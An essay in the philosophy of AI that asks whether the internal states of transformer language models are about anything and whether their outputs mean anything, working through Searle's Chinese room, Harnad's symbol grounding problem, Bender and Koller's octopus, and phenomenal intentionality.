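# Intentionality and Understanding in Predictive, Feed-Forward AI Systems

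## What the question is, and how a next-token predictor works

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers make one by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the program gets good at predicting the next word in documents that people have written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Can anything inside such a program be about the world outside it, and can the program understand anything? Philosophers argued over both questions for decades with older machines in mind, and language models have made the questions much less hypothetical.

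Someone types "The capital of France is" and a language model continues with "Paris". If the model was trained only on text, it has encountered the city only through writing. Between the prompt and the answer, it went through a series of internal states that caused it to produce "Paris" rather than "Lyon" or "banana". If one of those states seems to stand for Paris, what would make it stand for the city itself, rather than for the word or for nothing at all?

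### Aboutness

Philosophers call the property at issue *intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or stand for them. The term comes from a Latin verb for stretching or aiming and has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. An intention to visit Paris has intentionality, but so does a fear of Paris or the belief that it lies on the Seine. A book can also be about Paris, as Dennett and Haugeland observed in *Intentionality* (1987), but the city itself has no intentionality because it is not about anything.

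Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental state is directed at some object, and that this object has "intentional inexistence", which many readers take to mean that it need not exist (one can love Anna Karenina). He also held that no physical phenomenon is directed at anything. If that is right, nothing in a language model is about anything, because a computer is physical. But brains are physical too, so the same reasoning would show that the mind cannot be the brain, and Dennett and Haugeland note that this conclusion is far from generally accepted. Most people in the current debate instead look for a natural relation between a brain state and what it is about, such as Paris, and then ask whether a computer state could have the same relation.

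A machine's output can easily be about something in the way that writing is. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who know of him use them to talk about him. This is *derived* intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, a book's sentences get their intentionality from the states of mind of its author and readers. Those states have *original* intentionality, meaning they are about things by themselves. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. The computer would be a tool, even if naive users thought they had reached another person, and whatever its answers were about would be a by-product of human use.

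A language model that prints "Paris" looks very much like this automated encyclopedia, which was imaginary when Dennett and Haugeland described it. They call the theme persuasive but "not really an argument", though many people find the comparison decisive. They prefer to deny that even human mental states have a special, underived kind of aboutness. If they are right, people have no special aboutness for a model to lack, and the remaining question is whether the model's states do the same sort of representing as brain states.

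A *representation* is a state that stands for something and can be wrong about it; its *content* is what it represents as being so. The requirement that it can be wrong makes the question harder. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with an American drinks machine whose coin checker enters a certain state when a quarter goes in. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, and we want to say the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and thickness, its mechanism stays the same, but balboas now count as correct and American quarters count as slugs. In both countries, which coins count as errors depends on what the owners want the machine for.

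Anyone who attributes content to a language model faces the same difficulty. Suppose the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". That is false as a claim about Australia, but it may be quite a good guess at what people write, since people make that mistake. Anyone who says that some state inside the model represents the capital of Australia needs to explain what makes "Sydney" the model's own error, and not merely an output that disappoints its users.

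### Words, states and understanding

Three questions often travel together under the heading of "meaning":

1. Do the words that the system puts out mean anything?
2. Do its internal states represent anything?
3. Does the system understand anything?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A photocopier produces meaningful pages, but nobody thinks it has internal representations of what the pages are about. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and many philosophers and neuroscientists say that these cells represent edges, but nobody thinks a cell understands them. Both examples come from *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can have states with content, but explicitly decline to claim that the models understand language or anything else. They do argue that if the internal states have content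 of their own, the outputs can get their meaning from those states without a reader having to supply it.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* separates the questions in a similar way. It focuses mainly on the machine's internal states rather than the text it produces, and it treats the existence of representations as a first step towards beliefs and desires, with much still to show. Following either argument requires knowing what these internal states are.

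### From a line of text to a probability

Most language models today are *transformers*, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. The program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, for each token. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text is about France, banking or typography.

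The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies *attention*, which brings in context. For every token, the layer scores the relevance of that token and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens into the vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". Each layer has several attention *heads* that do this in parallel, and different heads can specialise in different relations between words. A multilayer perceptron, which is a small and more conventional network, then processes each vector separately.

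After the last layer, the program uses the vector at the final token to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. "Paris" might get 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.01, with the rest spread over tens of thousands of other tokens.

One run from input to probabilities is called a *forward pass*. The network is *feed-forward* because signals in a forward pass move only from earlier layers to later ones. In a *recurrent* network, later states feed back into earlier ones. To write more than one token, the program samples a token from the distribution or takes the most probable one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. This creates a loop through the written text, and people who think that understanding needs feedback disagree about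 whether such a loop counts.

A network's *weights* are the numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Its *activations* are the temporary patterns of numbers that arise while it processes a particular input. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model represents the world, they are asking about its activations.

Researchers have followed the activations for the question about France in some detail. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied several models that are small and old by present standards, chiefly GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers with twelve heads each. They wrote fifteen versions of the prompt and used each with fifteen countries, for 225 prompts. Then they read the vector at the final position after each layer as though it were the finished output.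 The country's name became noticeable in that vector at layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

They also replaced the output of individual heads, one at a time, with that head's average over all the prompts, which removed the information about which country was in question. The score of the correct capital fell most when they did this to two particular heads. These heads attend mainly to the country's name and carry it to the end of the sentence. A perceptron deep in the network then adds a component that pushes the vector from "France" towards "Paris". Lv and colleagues compare this procedure to applying a function, "get_capital(X)", to an argument.

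That mechanism is real, and it is evidence that something of interest happens between prompt and answer. But the experiment measures scores for words. "France" and "Paris" here name directions in the vector space that make those tokens more probable. We would expect to find a mechanism that leads from one word to the other whether the states represented a country and its capital or only two strings of letters.

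### What training rewards

A new network has random weights and predicts nonsense. *Pretraining* shows it real text, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the tokens which actually came next get higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down, the *loss*, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, given the tokens before it:

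$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and each word is one token. Suppose also that the model gives "France" a probability of 0.05 after "The capital of", then gives "is" 0.5 and "Paris" 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss terms for these three tokens are 3.00, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average is 1.30. If an adjustment raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 1.26. A token given a probability of 1 would add nothing to the loss, and one given a probability near 0 would add a great deal.

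This calculation involves only the word "France", not the country. If the next word in some novel is "Lyon", because a character is confused, the loss for that passage falls when the model gives "Lyon" a higher probability. Goldstein and Levinstein concede to the sceptic that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. A large part of the dispute is whether it puts indirect pressure on the model to do so, because tracking the world is a good way to predict what people write about it.

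Pretraining yields a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Developers then *fine-tune* it on examples of prompts with good replies. Next, people or other AI systems rate the model's own replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more probable. Developers commonly train a separate model first to predict the ratings, then use its predictions as the reward. For mathematics and programming, they often don't need raters because software can check whether the answer is right or the code runs.

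A fine-tuned model still outputs a probability for every token, but the probability now measures only how strongly the system tends to produce that token next. Before fine-tuning, it estimated how an existing document would continue. Ratings for accuracy also add a standard that the pretraining loss lacks, because whether "Canberra" gets a high rating depends on what Australia's capital is and on whether the rater knows it.

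Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that language models cannot reason because they only predict tokens. The argument leaves out fine-tuning, and the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. They are right, but this only removes a quick argument against the models. Finding out which capacities a given model has still requires examining it.

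Current systems have moved further from pure text prediction. In a 2026 blog post that shares its title with their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems that combine one or more language models with document retrieval, an external memory, tools, and the ability to run code or act in a computer environment. When such an *agent* runs a program and the error message goes back into its input, the next prediction depends on text that neither the model nor any human author composed. Developers train some robot models on images, joint positions and sequences of movements as well as language. "Next-token predictor" still accurately describes the first stage of training and the output of the language model at the core, but it describes the rest of an agent poorly. It is also unclear whether the content, if there is any, would belong to the base model or to the whole system as it runs.

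### The dictionary and the carousel

The worry that a machine given only words can never learn what they are about is older than language models. The classic statement is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese characters, which the learner must look up in turn. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round, because the learner goes from symbol to symbol without ever reaching what any of them means.

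Harnad gives two versions of the puzzle. In the first, someone learns Chinese this way as a second language, which he considers difficult but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, and Harnad thinks they succeed because they can draw on a language they already know and their experience of the world. In the second version, someone has to learn Chinese this way as a first language. He thinks this is impossible, and that a machine that works on symbols alone is in the same position. He asks how the meaning of its symbols could be intrinsic to the machine rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He saw the puzzle as a sharper form of John Searle's argument about a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules for characters he cannot read.

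Harnad's argument was about symbol systems. He defined a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens of arbitrary shape using explicit rules based only on those shapes. The tokens combine into larger strings, and the entire system can be interpreted systematically. He thought neural networks do not meet this definition because their patterns of connection do not decompose and recombine in the required way. He even hoped networks would help solve the grounding problem by learning to link names to sensory input. Language models are neural networks, so his argument does not apply to them unchanged. But in the basic case, developers train them only on text, without sensory input.

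Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the symbol grounding problem for language models. Unlike the shape of a symbol, the position of a model's vector is not arbitrary. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so the position of the vector for "Paris" reflects many facts about how people use the word. It does not follow that the vector has anything to do with the city, since the model's algebraic operations on it depend only on its numerical values and produce only more vectors. The vector grounding problem, as they call it, is to explain how a vector could refer to something in the world without an outside interpreter to give it meaning.

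"Grounding" has since become a popular word, and people who say that a model has it or lacks it often mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which one can illustrate with "Paris":

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about: here, the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a remembered view of the Seine.
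- Relational grounding connects it to other words or concepts, such as "France" and "capital".
- Communicative grounding is the work by which two speakers make sure that they both mean the French Paris and not the one in Texas.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as an entry in a database.

They take the referential sense to be basic, and argue for this by elimination, because each alternative they consider needs something else to connect it to the world. Linking the word "Seine" to a remembered view of the river doesn't explain what connects the view to the river, since the view is itself a representation. If the view is connected to the river by resembling it, then the resemblance grounds the word, rather than the link between word and view. Linking the word to a database entry or to neighbouring words leaves the same question open. So does agreement between speakers,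 since two people who settle on a common meaning must each already have meaningful representations. The argument allows one exception. Words such as "and" and "or" do not stand for things, so their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but accepts this step in the argument, that only the referential sense of "grounding", out of the five, matters to the problem. The argument does show that adding a camera or a database cannot by itself be the whole answer, and it counts against Harnad's own proposal to ground symbols in sensory representations. It has less force against philosophers who think that the meaning of most words, not just of "and", lies in their relations to other words, because they will not agree that relational grounding leaves anything out. The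 argument also doesn't explain what the referential connection consists in. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "referential grounding" for *whatever* connects a representation to its object, so saying that the model's state needs referential grounding in order to be about Paris restates the question about Paris more exactly.

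## The argument that handling symbols never produces understanding

John Searle thought that a program could never supply whatever connects a thinker's states to Paris. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

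His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but readers conclude that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

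### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols across the batches and which symbols to hand back, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, and readers outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. He has done everything Schank's computer does, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

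The abstract of the 1980 paper numbers its main propositions, one of which is that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. It does not number the steps that lead to that proposition, though Searle later recast the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". The original text needs these steps:

1. Programs are syntactic: they specify operations on symbols that the machine identifies by shape alone.
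2. Minds have content: the belief that it is raining is the belief it is because of what it represents.
3. Syntax does not suffice for content: something can perform all the right operations on symbols although the symbols mean nothing to it.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind or understanding anything.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. He concludes only that nothing could understand *solely* because it runs the right program, which is a narrower claim than people often suppose. He thinks that machines can think, since "we are precisely such machines", and that an artefact could too if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain. Whether a different chemistry could do this is an empirical question for him, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll.

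Searle also compares the computer to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. This comparison is weaker than the Chinese room, because a phone that simulates a pocket calculator does give you the sum, and understanding might be more like adding than like rain. Searle would reply that a calculator doesn't understand that "4" means 4, and that its users supply the arithmetic. But that reply restates premise 3, so the rainstorm comparison adds no independent support.

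### Looking for the understanding elsewhere

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. In the same way, a person can understand English although no single neuron does. People who give this reply reject premise 3, or at least deny that the room supports it.

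Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This refutes the systems reply only if a person must understand whatever any part of him understands, which its defenders need not grant. They can say that the man now contains two largely separate systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle finds this absurd. He says the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". The only reason to think the Chinese system understands, he argues, is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he adds, his stomach might understand things too, since at some level of description it also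 runs a program.

Each side can fairly accuse the other of assuming its conclusion. When Searle describes what the Chinese system knows, he describes what the man could report, and his opponents deny that the man is the system. But they have offered little evidence, apart from the system's output, that it understands. The thought experiment shows that a person can run a program without understanding what it is about. Premise 3 also requires that nothing else in the room understands.

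Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, defends a version of the systems reply for language models. He compares the man in the Chinese room to a computer's central processor, which can run a program for Chinese, quantum mechanics or the stock market. Nobody expects the processor itself to know about finance. Rapaport argues that understanding, if there is any, lies in the processor's execution of the program.

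The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can find its way about and hammer nails. People who give this reply can accept that syntax is not enough. They deny that premise 1 fully describes the machine, since a robot has causal connections with things such as hamburgers as well as a program. Searle points out that this concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more meaningless symbols.

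The man's ignorance proves even less in the robot case. If a connection with hamburgers gives one of the robot's states its content, it does so whether or not any component of the robot knows about the connection. People could see before anyone knew about retinas. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Searle that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model any new ability to refer, but they give a different reason. They think reference depends on whether the system's states have been selected for carrying information that guides successful behaviour, not on whether some other part of the system moves.

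### Rule books and learned weights

Schank's group wrote down what happens in restaurants for its program to use. Nobody writes the rules for a language model, and its learned weights contain no instruction such as "after squiggle, write squoggle". Does this difference affect the argument?

Searle's treatment of another reply suggests that he would say no. He considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replaces the neurons with water pipes. The man opens and closes the right valves and Chinese answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand them. For a language model, the man would not need pipes, because a forward pass is arithmetic that he could do with a pencil and a printed list of the weights. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and each token takes roughly two additions or multiplications per weight. At one operation a second,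 the man would take about eight years to produce his first token, and he would not have learned any Chinese by doing it.

The eight years do weaken the case for premise 3, although they give no reason to think it false. Picturing a man with a rule book makes it seem obvious that nothing in the room could understand anything, but the picture leaves out nearly everything that happens in a system of this size. Intuitions about a procedure that no one could take in as a whole are poor evidence.

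Learning could also matter because, on some theories, what a state represents depends partly on the history that selected it, and a learned state has a history that a hand-written rule lacks. Someone who holds such a theory can accept Searle's official conclusion that the program alone does not suffice for content. If the same weights had come together by chance, the program would be the same without the content. But it does not follow that a *trained* model lacks content, because a trained model also has the history.

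Recent restatements of Searle's case tend to leave this out. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the case to transformers while arguing that language models cannot bear moral responsibility. He compares them to a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet argues that training similarly teaches a transformer the statistical regularities of language, with no regard to truth, that its tokens relate only to other tokens, and that drawing one at random from a probability distribution is not a choice. He extends the argument to models that write out intermediate reasoning, since they generate the reasoning in the same way, and to models that take images, whose output he thinks still mainly reflects associations in text.

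Keshet is right that the randomness of sampling does not turn a process into an author, but the rest of his argument is less secure. His claim that sampling plays no part in training is true of pretraining, but not of the later stage in which developers reward a model's own replies, and rewards for correct answers favour more than resemblance to what people tend to write. Describing the mechanism as producing one token after another also proves little, since, as Rapaport notes, one can equally describe a person writing an essay as firing neurons. Keshet relies on Searle and Harnad for the claim that a transformer's aboutness is merely derived, so the doubts about premise 3 also apply to his argument.

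### The octopus

Searle's argument was about running a program, regardless of where the program came from. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) addressed learning in *Climbing towards NLU*, noting that in much recent work both the training process and the finished system have access only to linguistic form.

By *form* they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between forms and something outside language:

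$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. *M* includes the pair of "Open the window!" and the wish to have a certain window opened. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. This definition ties meaning to speakers' intentions, which not everyone would accept.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable on the sea floor. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" and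 "coconut" refer to, and sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and O can't offer anything useful.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a leading model at the time, on the bear emergency. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. When asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller argued that this addition problem was beyond any pure language model.

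The paper makes two claims that people often confuse. The *learning claim* is that a system trained only on form cannot, in principle, learn meaning. The *performance claim* is that such a system will reveal its lack of understanding when the conversation turns to something new, as A's did with the catapult and the bear. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly find new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

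The performance claim has turned out to be false. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports that by June 2022, a re-run of 80 everyday reasoning problems produced far fewer bizarre answers than the version of two years earlier. Current chatbots will design a coconut catapult from rope and driftwood and suggest a repair when the arm snaps, and they do not recommend punching the bear. Bender and Koller also predicted that a model trained only on Java code would be unable to execute a program. Rapaport cites a 2023 experiment by Bubeck and colleagues in which GPT-4 worked through Python code in plain English, without running it.

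One could object that these systems have learned from more than form. Bender and Koller allow that labelled examples can add something, and chatbots have been trained on many ratings and checked answers. But base models, trained only on text, also complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and Bender and Koller insist that the amount of text makes no difference. The models generalised, so they did not need to memorise infinitely many pairs.

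None of this bears on the learning claim, because a good set of instructions for a catapult is still only text. A system might produce it because its states are connected with ropes and coconuts, or because it has learned in great detail how "rope" and "coconut" behave in writing, and we can't tell which from the instructions alone. Bender and Koller reasoned the same way about translation. They wrote that if programs trained only on separate bodies of text in two languages came to translate as well as any others, it might turn out that accurate translation does not require understanding.

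Bender and Koller can say the same about catapults, but only by giving up an assumption. They predicted that the octopus would fail because they assumed that advice about the bear requires a mapping from words to things. Models now give such advice, so either the models have learned a mapping or the advice does not require one. If Bender and Koller drop the assumption, they can still claim that models cannot learn the mapping from text alone, but the octopus's failures no longer support that claim, and no conversation could count against it. They still have their argument that text does not carry enough signal to recover what it is about, but how much a learner can recover from text is at least partly an empirical question.

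### Whether the right syntax could be enough

Something like the octopus may soon exist. Sperm whales exchange patterned sequences of clicks, called codas, and researchers in the Cetacean Translation Initiative hope to train a model that predicts them. In principle, the model could produce codas that a whale would find convincing, even if no human understood the conversation. Rapaport calls this a "Whale Room". He thinks such a model could understand the whales if it had internal stand-ins for the things that interest them, but not otherwise.

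His reason is that premise 3 is false. Rapaport uses "syntax" for all relations among the marks inside a system, including the conceptual role of a word, and "semantics" for relations between those marks and the world. The sight of a rope and the sound of the word "rope" both reach the brain as patterns of neural firing, and when a child learns what the word means, the child's brain links the two patterns. This link is between two internal states, so Rapaport counts it as syntax. A computer with internal stand-ins for both things and words, and the right links among them, would therefore have what the brain has.

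In January 2025 he judged that language models did not yet have syntax of this kind, though models that take in images and sensor readings might acquire it. He agrees with Searle that a text-only model does not fully understand, but he thinks engineers can fill this gap. He also rejects the octopus paper's claim of impossibility, because readers regularly work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. However, those readers already know a language, as does Harnad's learner of Chinese as a second language.

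A more serious difficulty is explaining what makes a stand-in represent ropes. The child's visual pattern came from a rope, by way of light and the eye, and Rapaport classes such a relation to the world as semantics. If this relation helps determine what the pattern is about, syntax is not sufficient. Otherwise, it is hard to see why numbers derived from photographs should do more for a model than numbers derived from words. Rapaport's theory is more convincing about what a system needs to use words with understanding than about what makes its states about anything.

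### Whether aboutness needs consciousness

In 1980 Searle said that brains have the causal power to produce intentionality, but he did not say what that power consists in. He later tied intentionality to consciousness through his *connection principle*, on which a state is intentional only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. Kriegel (2013) lists Searle's work of the early 1990s among the key texts of a research programme on *phenomenal intentionality*. "Phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like for whoever has it.

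For decades most philosophers had assumed that the felt character of experience, or phenomenology, was independent of the mind's aboutness, or intentionality, as Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) explain in *Consciousness and Intentionality*. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argued instead that phenomenology alone determines one kind of intentionality, which is found throughout human mental life. On this view, a state has its content *by virtue of* its felt character, not just because a law of nature links the two, as *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* makes clear. Pitt, Farkas and Mendelovici defend a stronger version that allows no other kind of intentionality, though relatively few people hold it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*. If the stronger version is right, a language model that is not conscious has no intentionality of its own, however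 well it performs. Someone who rejects the link between phenomenology and intentionality can allow that a program might understand without being conscious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out.

The best argument for the link starts from a weakness in its rivals. Suppose that a state is about whatever causes it. Pitt (2018) lists three problems that have dogged such theories:

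- *Quine's Problem*: wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a state that rabbits cause has an equal claim to be about either.
- *The Disjunction Problem*: a cow on a dark night may trigger the state that horses usually trigger. If the state is about whatever triggers it, it represents "horse or cow in the dark", and nobody ever mistakes a cow for a horse.
- *The Stopping Problem*: a chain of causes runs from the rabbit through the light to the retina and the optic nerve, and nothing in the chain marks one link as the thing represented.

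The last of these is especially awkward for a language model. The causes of its state for "Paris" include the token in the prompt, the sentences in the training data, the beliefs of the people who wrote them and, further back, the city. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality add that human thoughts do have definite contents. When you think about a rabbit, you know you are not thinking about undetached rabbit parts or your optic nerve. If physical relations cannot account for this, they argue, something else must, and the obvious candidate is what it is like to think the thought.

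Naturalists, who want to explain aboutness in terms the sciences could accept, mainly reply that it depends on selection as well as causes. On their view, a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Responding to horses helped the creature and responding to cows in the dark did not, so responding to a cow counts as an error. Likewise, if training keeps a model's state because it helps the model get facts about Paris right, there is a reason to trace the causal chain back as far as the city. This account handles mistakes fairly well and gives at least a principled way to choose a link in the chain. It helps much less with the rabbit parts, since any creature selected for catching rabbits was also selected for catching their parts.

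It is also far from clear that consciousness does better at determining what a thought is about. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that the theory requires felt character and content to vary together in a particular way, and that its defenders have not established this. They doubt that phenomenology determines any content outside perception. It is hard to say what about the feel of thinking that Canberra is a capital would make the thought about Canberra. Nobody has an adequate naturalist account of conscious experience either. Pitt reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a commitment to the link between consciousness and content "intellectual suicide" for this reason.

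Krzanowski (2025), who sides with the sceptics, argues against the link between consciousness and meaning in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs with full attention and no idea what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him, so even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its words. The example shows that being conscious while producing signs is not enough to understand them, but it does not refute Horgan and Tienson, who can reply that the copier experiences the shapes in front of him but lacks the further experience of reading them.

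Naturalists can also question how definite human thoughts are. People thinking about Paris have seldom decided whether they mean to include the suburbs, yet nobody concludes that they aren't thinking about Paris. If a brain state can be about Paris despite this vagueness, some vagueness in what a model's state refers to does not show that the state is about nothing.

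## Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Suppose a visitor to Paris asks a chatbot where to eat a sandwich outdoors and gets this reply: "The bank below the Pont Neuf has steps to sit on, and it is quiet at noon." Assume that nobody had written this sentence before and that nobody at the company running the chatbot had it in mind. The visitor goes to the bridge, walks down to the Seine, and finds the steps. Did the sentence mean that there were steps by the river, or did the visitor read that into a meaningless string of characters?

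What a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who wants a patient called Mary to have her medicine at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at her room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because that is what the doctor's words meant, even though he meant Mary at six.

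Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* sets out the best-known account of what a speaker means, which Paul Grice proposed in 1957. On this account, the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. Most philosophers in this dispute doubt that chatbots have such intentions, but they disagree about whether a chatbot's words can still have a *literal meaning*, a meaning of their own on a particular occasion. In English, "bank" can mean a riverside or a financial institution, so the dictionary alone doesn't settle what a sentence containing it means on a particular occasion.

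### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models lack these intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her sentence true. They conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about. If the chatbot has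 no intention about banks, then nothing determines which kind of bank its sentence is about, or whether "it" stands for the bank or the bridge.

They extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain, so what the word means depends on which English the speaker is using. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to determine which one it belongs to. An implicit intention is enough to do this, without a conscious decision. Sita has such an intention if she has a concept that corresponds to the word and a thought containing that concept explains why she speaks.

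Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the second premise is weaker. They point out that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish. This shows that the architecture does not determine what a model's vectors are about, but much the same is true of neurons. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment, but that is true only until attention brings in the context. Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that the resulting vectors separate the senses of ambiguous words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that sorting occurrences of "bank" into two groups is not the same as having a concept of a riverside.

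### Borrowed names and logical words

People often use words whose meaning they could not have established themselves. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that language models can too. In a version of their main example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she had never heard of him before and her only belief about him is wrong. She refers to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Models also get their words from such a community, since their inputs are, as Mandelkern and Linzen write, "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

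Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy can refer to Peano even if she is ignorant about him, but they say she has to defer to the people she got the name from. Saul Kripke, whose work made this picture of names famous, required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people who passed it on. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have not borrowed the name's reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say Lucy defers because she acquired a concept of Peano from the website, which explains her later use of the name, and they deny that models acquire such concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen had already written that the intention would have to be very slight, roughly an intention to belong to the linguistic community, and that they saw no clear argument that a model could not have it.

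The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that an AI system's name refers to whatever is the main causal source of the information that its training data associate with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, then on this view a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to letting training data alone fix reference, but it is weaker if the prompt counts too, because attention can bring in information about the customer. Borrowing reference from English speakers would connect "Pont Neuf" with the bridge, but it would not settle whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution, since English speakers use the word for both.

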